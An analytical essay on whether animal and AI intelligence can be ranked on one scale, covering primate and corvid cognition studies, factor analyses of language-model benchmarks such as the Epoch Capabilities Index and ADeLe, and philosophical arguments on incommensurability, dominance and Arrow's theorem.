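This ranking depends on what observers notice and consider worth reporting. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that three genera (the chimpanzees and bonobos, the orang-utans, and the capuchins) accounted for 96% of the tool use recorded in an earlier collection of this kind. The tool-use scores of most other primates therefore rest on very few reports or none. Adjusting for the number of articles helps, but it can't correct for an observer who sees a chimpanzee's odd behaviour as an invention and a lemur's as an accident.

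Reader and colleagues think their results rule out the view that primate minds consist of many modules that evolved independently. But they accept that distinct abilities may have evolved together, since a larger brain, for example, might improve several of them at once.

### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published a comparison of 36 species, from birds to great apes, on two tests of self-control. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to keep going to the ends instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In the other test, the animal repeatedly finds food under one container, then watches the experimenter move it to another and has to choose the new container. Great apes did best, and absolute brain size predicted a species'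 performance better than brain size relative to body size.

Only seven of the species were birds. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows, and compared their scores with those of the species tested earlier.

| Species | Correct responses | Brain volume (cm³) |
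|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orang-utan | 99.1% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97.0% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 |
| Coyote | 95.0% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92.0% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80.0% | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |

Ravens matched chimpanzees on the test, although their brains are about a twenty-fifth of the size, so absolute brain size is a poor guide to performance across such different animals. The test can't separate the best performers, because several species score close to 100%. Coyotes beat wolves by almost 18 percentage points, although the two are close relatives and wolves have larger brains, but few people would conclude that coyotes are that much more intelligent. Kabadayi and colleagues argue that the task measures whether an animal can hold back a movement, rather than self-control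 in the usual sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

Prior experience probably affects performance on the tube task. An animal that has never encountered a transparent surface may not know that it can't reach through one. Four of the seven bird species in the original study improved significantly over their ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning about the tube. The ravens, crows and jackdaws, which had all encountered transparent materials before, didn't improve significantly. Some of the gaps in the ranking may therefore reflect differences in the animals' experience with transparent materials.

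### Differences between species and within them

The primate rankings compare species or genera, whereas the general factor in human test scores comes from comparing individuals. A general factor can exist between species without existing among individuals of the same species, and vice versa. Six imaginary animals, three from each of two species, can illustrate this.

| | Memory | Self-control |
|---|---|---|
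| Species 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Species 2 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

The second species is better at both tasks, so a study of many species like these would find a strong general factor, even though the animals with better memories within each species have worse self-control. Conversely, if illness lowers all of a sick animal's scores, individuals will show a general factor even if the species all have the same averages. Reader and colleagues warn against assuming that their factor is the same as the human one.

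Studies of individuals have had mixed results. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, 11 tasks and found that performance across the tasks was related. But in 2012, Esther Herrmann and Josep Call found clusters of abilities in chimpanzees rather than one general factor.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) review this research in *The evolution of general intelligence* and conclude that recent studies are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They add that researchers who find a statistical factor still have to show that it corresponds to reasoning and flexible behaviour. Researchers have done much more of this work with rodents than with primates or birds.

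In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled the published correlations between cognitive tasks in non-human animals and found an average of 0.18, which they considered weak support for general intelligence. They also criticised earlier studies for using factor analysis without checking its assumptions. One problem is that a small set of tasks can make a weak general factor look almost as strong as the human one. With four tasks that all correlate at 0.18, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.18)/4, or about 39%, of the variation, which is close to the human figure of 40% to 50%. But four uncorrelated tasks would give 25%, and with ten tasks that correlate at 0.18 the share falls to 26%.

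The low average doesn't rule out a stronger general ability, because animal tests can be unreliable. Suppose animals' scores on the same test on two days correlate at only 0.4. Random error would then reduce a true correlation of 0.45 between two such tests to 0.45 × 0.4, or 0.18. Experimenters would need to test the same animals repeatedly on each task to find out how much of the low correlation is due to error.

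### Birds that store food

Birds that store food are a better example for pluralists than any of these averages. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, hides seeds in thousands of places and finds them again months later. Oldenburg and colleagues use it to argue that minds suited to different ways of life can't be ranked. Natural selection may have given the bird an excellent memory for places without making it better at anything else.

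In a 1995 experiment, Deborah Olson and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three species of jay that depend less on stored food. The nutcrackers did best of the four species at remembering locations, but not at remembering colours. Greater hunger should have helped them with both tasks, so motivation explains this pattern less easily than it would explain a single success or failure.

In a 2020 paper subtitled "There Is Not One Cognition", Juliane Bräuer and colleagues argued that many species are exceptional in one area and poor in others, because skills such as using tools, cooperating and following a pointing finger evolved separately under different pressures. In their view, researchers overrate humanlike skills and expect skills to occur together in other animals because they do in people.

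This criticism applies to the ranking of 62 primates. People recognise invention, tool use and deception as signs of cleverness in one another. The five counts don't include memory for places, and Reader and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't show whether it varies independently.

Realists can reply that an animal may have a special ability in addition to a general one. A nutcracker could have the same general learning ability as a jay plus an unusually good memory for places. Deaner et al. and Reader et al. both accept that the two kinds of ability can coexist. Burkart et al. add that some apparent specialities may be products of general ability. They distinguish primary modules, which develop automatically, from secondary modules, which an animal builds by learning something until it becomes automatic. Reading is a human example of a secondary module, since fluent readers recognise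 words without effort even though writing is too recent for a reading module to have evolved. Raising young animals without the chance to practise a skill would help show which kind of module it depends on.

The reply would be too easy if realists could wait for the results and then call every broad advantage general and every narrow one special. A general ability should predict how well species do on tasks not used to estimate it. Reader and colleagues, for example, predict that high-scoring primates that seldom use tools in the wild will prove able to use them in the right circumstances. Rooks are an encouraging case from outside the primates, since they use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild. A harder test would be whether the same species still came out ahead on tasks drawn from what many different animals need to do, such as finding seeds hidden months earlier.

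## Putting AI systems and people on one scale

Researchers can also use factor analysis on AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) as a test. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation, more than g usually accounts for in people. They called the factor achievement rather than intelligence because it seemed to reflect accumulated knowledge, with little sign of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

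*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single factor, across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. In 2023, however, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

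The research group Epoch AI combines each model's benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Old models were never tested on the new benchmarks, and developers stop reporting results for a benchmark once every model scores close to 100%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, solved this by giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is

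score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, the three models should score 73%, 88% and 95%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks.

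The numbers are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150. A model's number can shift slightly when new models join the data, even if its own benchmark results haven't changed. A model needs at least four benchmark results to be included. A highly specialised model may rank low despite being excellent in its field.

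The case for using one number is that benchmarks rank models in largely similar orders. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another coding benchmark does. However, some pairs had only five models in common, and correlations tend to be higher between benchmarks that cover models from many years.

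### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why models' scores on different benchmarks correlate. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve them all. School marks could correlate for the same reason. If some schools can afford good teachers in every subject and others can't afford them in any, marks in French and physics will rise and fall together, even if learning French doesn't help with physics.

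Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. But Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in a second, much weaker component of the scores, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on this component were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but relatively poor at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had focused on coding and on tasks that a model carries out by itself, which at the time hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

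A benchmark unlike anything in the training data would be a better test. If scores on it still followed the general component, that would favour the deep explanation. Outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks meet this condition. Developers could run a more direct experiment by training a model heavily on one skill and checking which others improve.

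### Taking out the passage of time

Newer models are better at almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. If release date accounts for 60% of the variation on each of two benchmarks, and the remaining variation is uncorrelated between them, the scores will correlate at 0.6.

In an April 2026 study of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line relating scores to release dates, then analysed how far each model fell above or below the line. Release dates accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer removed the date trend, the first principal component accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Most of the general factor therefore remained,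 so it isn't just a result of newer models being better.

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis in each, using benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
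| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the general factor was strongest when every company was building larger models of the same kind, and it weakened once they began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, tools and code.

The samples are too small to support this. Three points always lie in a plane, so with three models, two components account for all the variation and the first accounts for at least half. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for about 60% on average by chance, so the final figure of 64% isn't evidence of anything more than chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models for a significance test. In the tests that were possible, no second factor was statistically significant.

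The fall between the second and third periods is based on more models, but it may have another explanation. In the five-benchmark version of the analysis, the average score rose from 59% to 80% between these periods. As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, their scores differ less and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, which lowers correlations even if the models haven't become more specialised.

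Krakauer finds further signs of specialisation after subtracting the first component from the scores, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. After the subtraction, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, as if strength in one area came with weakness in another. Because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights, what is left of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative remainder on at least one other. Five such remainders with similar spreads will correlate at about −0.25 on average, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The arithmetic doesn't determine which benchmarks go together, so it may still be informative that competition mathematics paired with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

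### Size, data and the choice of models

Models released on the same day can also differ greatly in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor largely reflects the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Human populations have nothing comparable, so psychologists' methods don't account for it. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an earlier method that also tried to relate abilities to scale.

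Size could still be a common cause, like the mental speed that Jensen proposed for g. But realists also need a common process, and size is an amount of resources, not a way of using them.

Larger models also usually train on more text, which includes more chemistry, law and computer code. As in Thomson's model, many small pieces of knowledge could then produce a general factor without any general ability. Developers also know which benchmarks their rivals will report, and they work to improve on all of them.

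The choice of models also matters, because factor analysis detects only what varies within a sample. The ADeLe Team, who developed a different way of testing models, point out that human abilities have a stable structure, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months. This may be why Burnell's group found three factors and Ilić and Gignac found one. These analyses also leave out most specialised programs. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, can't answer a science question or fix a bug, so it is never included. If researchers included hundreds of such programs and scored them zero on everything they can't attempt, the general factor would be much weaker.

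### Why people don't fit on the same line

The Epoch index has a more basic problem when we add people to it. Its formula gives a more capable test-taker a higher expected score on every benchmark, because all the curves slope upwards. If people are above a model on the scale, they should beat it on every benchmark, apart from random error.

People can score above an AI model on one benchmark and below it on another, which no position on a single scale can represent. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few examples of a pattern being transformed. Average people solve 77% of them, and science and engineering graduates solve 98%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, experts in the right field score 81%, but highly educated people from other fields score only 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models, by contrast,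 have scored well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

One way to keep AI systems and people on a single scale is to remove the benchmarks that don't fit it. Researchers who added people to the index in 2026 had to leave out eight benchmarks that are easy for humans. The resulting scale looks consistent only because it excludes much of what people do better than AI systems.

### An index with four axes

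In September 2026 the same researchers replaced the single line with four axes. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights for how much it depends on each ability. The model multiplies abilities by weights, adds up the results, subtracts the difficulty and converts the total into an expected score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score guessing would produce.

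An example with two axes shows why this helps. Suppose a puzzle benchmark depends only on abstract reasoning and a science benchmark only on knowledge, both with weights of 1 and difficulties of 0. A person has an ability level of 2 in reasoning and −2 in knowledge, while an AI model has −1 and 2. The person should get 88% on the puzzles and the AI model 27%. On the science questions, where guessing gives 25%, the person should get 34% and the AI model 91%.

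The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most, rather than deciding its meaning in advance. The analysis grouped people into nine "tiers", from the average person to committees of experts. The positions below date from late August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above the average person and close to skilled generalists, but below experts |
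| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Advanced science questions and research-level mathematics | Above every tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question-answering | Older tests of reading and common sense | Below people, but nobody had run these tests on the best models |

Many of these science benchmarks reward broad recall, so scoring above every tier is less impressive than it sounds. On one set of chemistry questions, chemists with doctorates scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. A model is trained on text about every speciality in chemistry, including those outside any one chemist's expertise.

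Four axes predicted much better than one when tested on scores that weren't used to fit them, with a lead of about thirty times the margin of error. They also predicted better than three. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for AI models alone. It tested 65 models on 163 tasks and combined a general factor with several further dimensions. From a model's answers to 16 questions, this method could predict its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than seven percentage points. The general factor was useful, but a single dimension couldn't match that accuracy.

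### How much the four-axis index assumes

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, many sets of axes fit equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different ones. The researchers had to add two assumptions to get consistent results.

The first assumption was that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as its members. This is reasonable for science questions, but nobody has shown that chemists are at least as good as other graduates at visual puzzles or office work. The second, milder assumption was that each new model in a family probably improves on the last, though the data could override this. Both assumptions help the calculation, but they also build in part of the answer, so if human experts come out ahead of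 generalists on every axis, we can't treat that as a discovery about people.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. In these four runs, all the human tiers were on average much lower on the agentic axis and somewhat higher on fluid intelligence, where even the best AI models were below the average person. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. So we can't determine from the data whether the best models of August 2026 had overtaken the average person at abstract puzzles, even though the index gives a position for each.

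The human tiers also combine scores from different groups of people. The skilled generalist's scores come from science graduates on one benchmark, people with or working towards doctorates in other subjects on a second, and a single computer science student on a set of competition mathematics problems. That student didn't especially like mathematics and scored 40%. The average person's score on a test of visual physics comes from three volunteers. No one took all the tests, so the tiers can't show whether people who do well on one tend to do well on the others.

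The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, unlike the formula in process overlap theory. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. This failure may reflect the shortage of data more than how people or models solve problems.

### Rating the tasks instead of comparing the test-takers

The ADeLe method (short for "annotated demand levels") avoids many of these problems by measuring the questions first. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for how much a question demands of the person or system answering it. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more.

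In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To predict where Sally will look, the test-taker has to realise she doesn't know about the move. This question might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for reasoning about quantities. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all the scales. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the ones five people settled on after discussion.

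They then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they:

1. selected the questions on which no other demand was higher than the one they were measuring,
2. worked out how often the model succeeded at each level of demand, and
3. fitted a curve to find the level at which it would succeed half the time.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Adding enough copies of the hardest questions would lower that average below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. The score also doesn't depend on other models, whereas a value on the Epoch index depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data.

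The result is an ability profile for each model. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's abilities add up to more than the task's demands, but Zhou and colleagues would predict failure because its ability on the second scale is too low. Differences in what tasks demand also explain some of the contradictory reports about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

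To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate prediction program for each model. They then measured how often the program gave a question the model had answered correctly a higher chance of success than one it hadn't. Guessing would score 50%. The programs scored 84% for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for unfamiliar tasks and 75% for whole benchmarks left out of their training. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 69% on new benchmarks. Microsoft advertises about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but this seems to be the figure for new questions from familiar tasks.

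This is good evidence that the ratings capture something about what makes questions hard for language models, but weaker evidence that there are 18 separate abilities. Some demands tend to occur together in existing benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues found that six scales predicted almost as well as the whole set.

A pluralist could object that a task's demands depend on who is doing it, since multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator. ADeLe can detect this kind of mismatch. A calculator would succeed at enormous sums but fail the simplest word problem, so its success wouldn't fall steadily as the rated demand for quantitative reasoning rose, and a single ability level would describe it badly. The language models' success mostly did fall as demand rose, although less steeply on some scales, such as knowledge of the social sciences. The scales therefore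 suit language models reasonably well, but the study didn't test people, animals or robots on them.

The list of scales draws on research into people, animals and machines, so it has a better claim to generality than a human IQ test. But the team accepts that every such list is "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand it (supplement to the *Nature* version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

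### Whether human tests work on language models

Perhaps the simplest way to compare AI models with people is to give both the same psychological tests. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, describes models that reached the top human levels for verbal comprehension on a Wechsler test, and others that matched or beat people on problems like Raven's matrices. It also reports that models' performance can fall sharply when experimenters modify the task, which suggests that the original score didn't mean what the same score would mean for a person.

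*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparing the scores also requires measurement invariance. The clearest failures come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also lacked the five-factor structure found in people, even when a standard check of the questionnaire's consistency gave good results. This shows that the usual checks can miss the problem, but not that intelligence tests fail in the same way, since questions about one's own personality, unlike those on intelligence tests, have no correct answers.

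Haznitrama and colleagues gave cognitive tests to people and AI models. In one test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes. The test-taker opens boxes to find it, then looks for the next token, which is never in a box that has already held one. A perfect score is 1. The 11 human participants averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the full record, so they had nothing to remember, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on pictures and 0.99 when the experimenters added a description in words that contained no new information.

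People had trouble remembering where they had looked, whereas models already had a record but struggled to use it. A score of 0.9 could therefore reflect a memory lapse in a person and a misread picture in a model. On Raven-type puzzles, people got 81% right with pictures and about 44% with strings of symbols, while models tended to do better with symbols.

Haznitrama and colleagues then checked whether people and models found the same parts of the tests hard. Eight of the ten models showed no meaningful positive relationship with people, and some did relatively well where people did badly. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely as people matched one another. With so few participants this is only suggestive, but it means that a test could be unsuitable for comparing people with most models and still work for a few.

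A better comparison would give the same questions to many people and many models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2024 study that did this with 155 people and about 70 AI systems and used their answers to estimate several skills for each. Fitting everyone to the same scales doesn't establish measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same skills in the same way in both groups, so researchers would still have to check each question. Dropping the questions that fail makes the comparison fairer but also removes evidence of how people and models differ.

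## When "more intelligent than" has a meaning

The self-comparison argument, which Oldenburg and colleagues give as the pluralist's reason for rejecting rankings, goes wrong in its final step. According to the argument, a fair test has to take a system's exact body and environment into account, and no other system shares them, so we can only compare the system with itself. No test could then put two different systems on one scale. But suppose desert ants find their nest on 95 of 100 trips across the salt pan, and hikers find their car on 80 of 100 walks in a forest. Each figure is relative to a particular agent in a particular place, and 95 is still more than 80. The forest may be harder, so the comparison may not tell us much. That is a reason to doubt that the two percentages measure the same thing, but the argument depends on the much stronger claim that we can't compare them at all.

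The argument would also forbid comparing two people. If one child grew up on a farm and another in a city, and one is short-sighted and the other isn't, then by the same reasoning neither can read better than the other. A woman couldn't even read better than she did at five, because her body and surroundings have changed. A pluralist can reasonably answer that two people are similar enough for such differences not to matter. But that makes comparability a matter of degree, and we would have to find out by experiment whether an ant and a bee are similar enough too.

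One way to make the contest fairer is to swap the environments. Imagine these success rates:

| | Salt pan | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 95% | 10% |
| Hiker | 20% | 80% |

The ant and the hiker each did better in their home environment, as a pluralist would expect, and this is a good reason not to call either the better navigator overall. But the hiker could have scored 97% on the salt pan and so beaten the ant in both places. The self-comparison argument rules out that result before any test is run.

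Swapping has its own problems, because a body can fail in an unfamiliar place for reasons that have little to do with thinking. An octopus would do badly in any maze on dry land. Testing both systems somewhere new to both removes the home advantage, but the new place may still resemble one system's home, as a beach resembles the salt pan and a park resembles the forest. The choice of new places therefore partly determines which system scores higher, much as the choice of reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's formula.

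### No common unit

Pluralists can drop the self-comparison argument and still say that different intelligences have no common measure. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls two items incommensurable if no single unit measures the value of both, and incomparable if no relation such as "better than" or "equally good" holds between them. The word "incommensurable" comes from the Greek discovery that no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, though the diagonal is still longer than the side. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays gives a moral example in which one option can be better than another "without being better by 2.34 units".

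So a pluralist who has shown that bats and people share no unit of intelligence still has to show that neither is more intelligent.

Chang also insists that every comparison must be made in some respect. Chalk and cheese, for example, are easy to compare for taste. If the respect doesn't apply to one of the items, Chang calls them noncomparable, as the number four and a rotten egg are for tastiness. Pluralists who call cross-species comparison a category error seem to have something like this in mind. But that would mean "intelligent" doesn't apply to ants, say, or doesn't apply to people, and pluralists think it applies to both. They could say the word changes its meaning, as "sharp" does between knives and musical notes, which is why no knife is sharper than a note. Then they would need to explain what "intelligent" means in each case.

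Some pairs of animals are hard to rank even when "intelligent" clearly applies to both. For example, neither a chimpanzee nor a Clark's nutcracker may seem more intelligent than the other. If they were exactly equal, a nutcracker with a slightly better memory would be more intelligent than the chimpanzee, but it doesn't seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls this pattern of reasoning the small improvement argument. It concludes that neither animal is more intelligent than the other and that they are not equally intelligent.

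Chang thinks such pairs can still be comparable, because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo to someone hopeless, each slightly worse than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor. Chang argues that one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

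But a similar argument would show that nobody ever goes bald, since losing one hair never makes the difference. John Broome and others prefer to say that "better than" is vague. On their view, one of the three ordinary relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, but it is indeterminate which. Who is right matters little for the dispute about intelligence, because both views allow that Mozart is better than the hopeless sculptor, and likewise that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a nutcracker that can hardly learn anything.

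### Better at everything

The safest ranking of whole systems uses dominance. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Here are four imaginary systems:

| | Navigation | Memory | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Q | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| R | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 1 |

P dominates Q, and P, Q and R all dominate S. R remembers better than P or Q but navigates worse, so dominance doesn't rank R against either. The method needs no common unit for memory and navigation. It doesn't even need equal steps between the scores in a column, because only their order matters.

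Dominance leaves most pairs unranked once the list of abilities gets long. If two systems' abilities are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n abilities. The chance is one in four for three abilities, one in 512 for ten, and one in 131,072 for the 18 scales of the ADeLe method. Positive correlations between abilities make dominance much more likely, which is why a new AI model can come close to dominating one from two years earlier. Dominance is rare between people and AI models, and Leike and Hutter's proof shows that it never happens if we include every computable environment.

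In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) study words like "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", which depend on several dimensions. They think dominance leaves too much unranked to be what we mean by such words. A marathon runner with one bad tooth is surely healthier than a heart patient with perfect teeth, although neither dominates the other. But they also report a theorem by John Weymark that makes dominance hard to improve on. It shows that dominance is the only rule that uses just the order of systems on each ability, treats all abilities alike, compares any two systems without looking at the rest, never contradicts itself, respects dominance and works for all possible profiles.

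### Going round in circles

A natural way to rank more pairs is to count wins. A beats B if it does better on most tasks. With three tasks and three systems, this can go wrong:

| | Maze | Puzzle box | Memory game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A beats B in the maze and the memory game. B beats C in the maze and at the puzzle box. C beats A at the puzzle box and in the memory game. So A is ahead of B, B is ahead of C, and C is ahead of A, which means no ranking of the three fits these results.

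This happens with real systems. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models on formal logic questions. GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers, Qwen1.5 was faster and more accurate than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. The paper reports such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects examined.

They had to search for such cycles, though. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and measures, counting wins gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random orders. One reason is that, with an odd number of measures, cycles can't arise if we can line up the systems so that scores on each measure fall as we move away from its top scorer in either direction. In one subject, the most accurate of three models was also the slowest, the fastest was the least accurate, and the third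 was in the middle on both counts and gave the shortest answers. A different model did best on each measure, but the middle model beat each of the others on two of the three.

The 94% figure makes the method look better than it is, because four of the six measures were slightly different ways of counting correct answers. With one measure each of accuracy, speed and length, the figure was 81%. Nobody knows what it would be for a crow, an octopus and a language model on tasks that have little in common.

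### What the average depends on

Averaging never produces a cycle, because it gives each system a single number. But the order of the numbers can depend on the units.

| | First task | Second task | Average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

X is ahead until we take square roots, and then Y is, even though the square roots don't change who does better on either task. Researchers face this choice between scales quite often. For example, they could score an animal's search by the area it covers or by the radius of that area, and the radius is proportional to the square root of the area.

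Multiplying the scores avoids part of the problem. X gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and Y gets 0.25, and Y stays ahead after the square roots. Changing from metres to feet on one task multiplies every system's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss this method for abilities that have a true zero. Someone still has to choose each ability's weight, which is now an exponent. A system that scores zero on any ability that counts also gets zero overall, so if language counts, a bat without language would get the same score as a stone.

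### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that these difficulties are not a matter of bad luck with methods. Alexander applied the theorem with environments as the voters. Abilities can be the voters too, with systems as the candidates. We might want a way of combining abilities that meets six conditions:

- It uses only the order of the systems on each ability.
- It ranks every pair, without cycles.
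- It works whatever the systems' profiles are.
- A system that beats another on every ability ranks above it.
- The order of two systems depends only on how those two perform.
- No single ability always decides.

If there are at least three systems and a finite number of abilities, no method meets all six conditions. Counting the abilities on which one system beats another can produce cycles, dominance leaves some pairs unranked, and averaging uses more information than the order of the systems on each ability.

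Ranking models by win rate, another popular method, breaks the fifth condition. A model's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons that it wins across all tasks and opponents. Zhang and Hardt (2024) give a small example in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. Three models take nine tasks. From best to worst, the order is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on three, and 3, 1, 2 on two. Models 1 and 2 each win 10 of 18 comparisons, so they tie. A fourth model is then added, which loses to model 2 on every task but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 now has 19 wins out of 27 and model 1 has 16, so model 2 moves ahead although neither model has changed. Gordienko and colleagues found a real case in which adding Llama 2, the least accurate of 16 models on that subject, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

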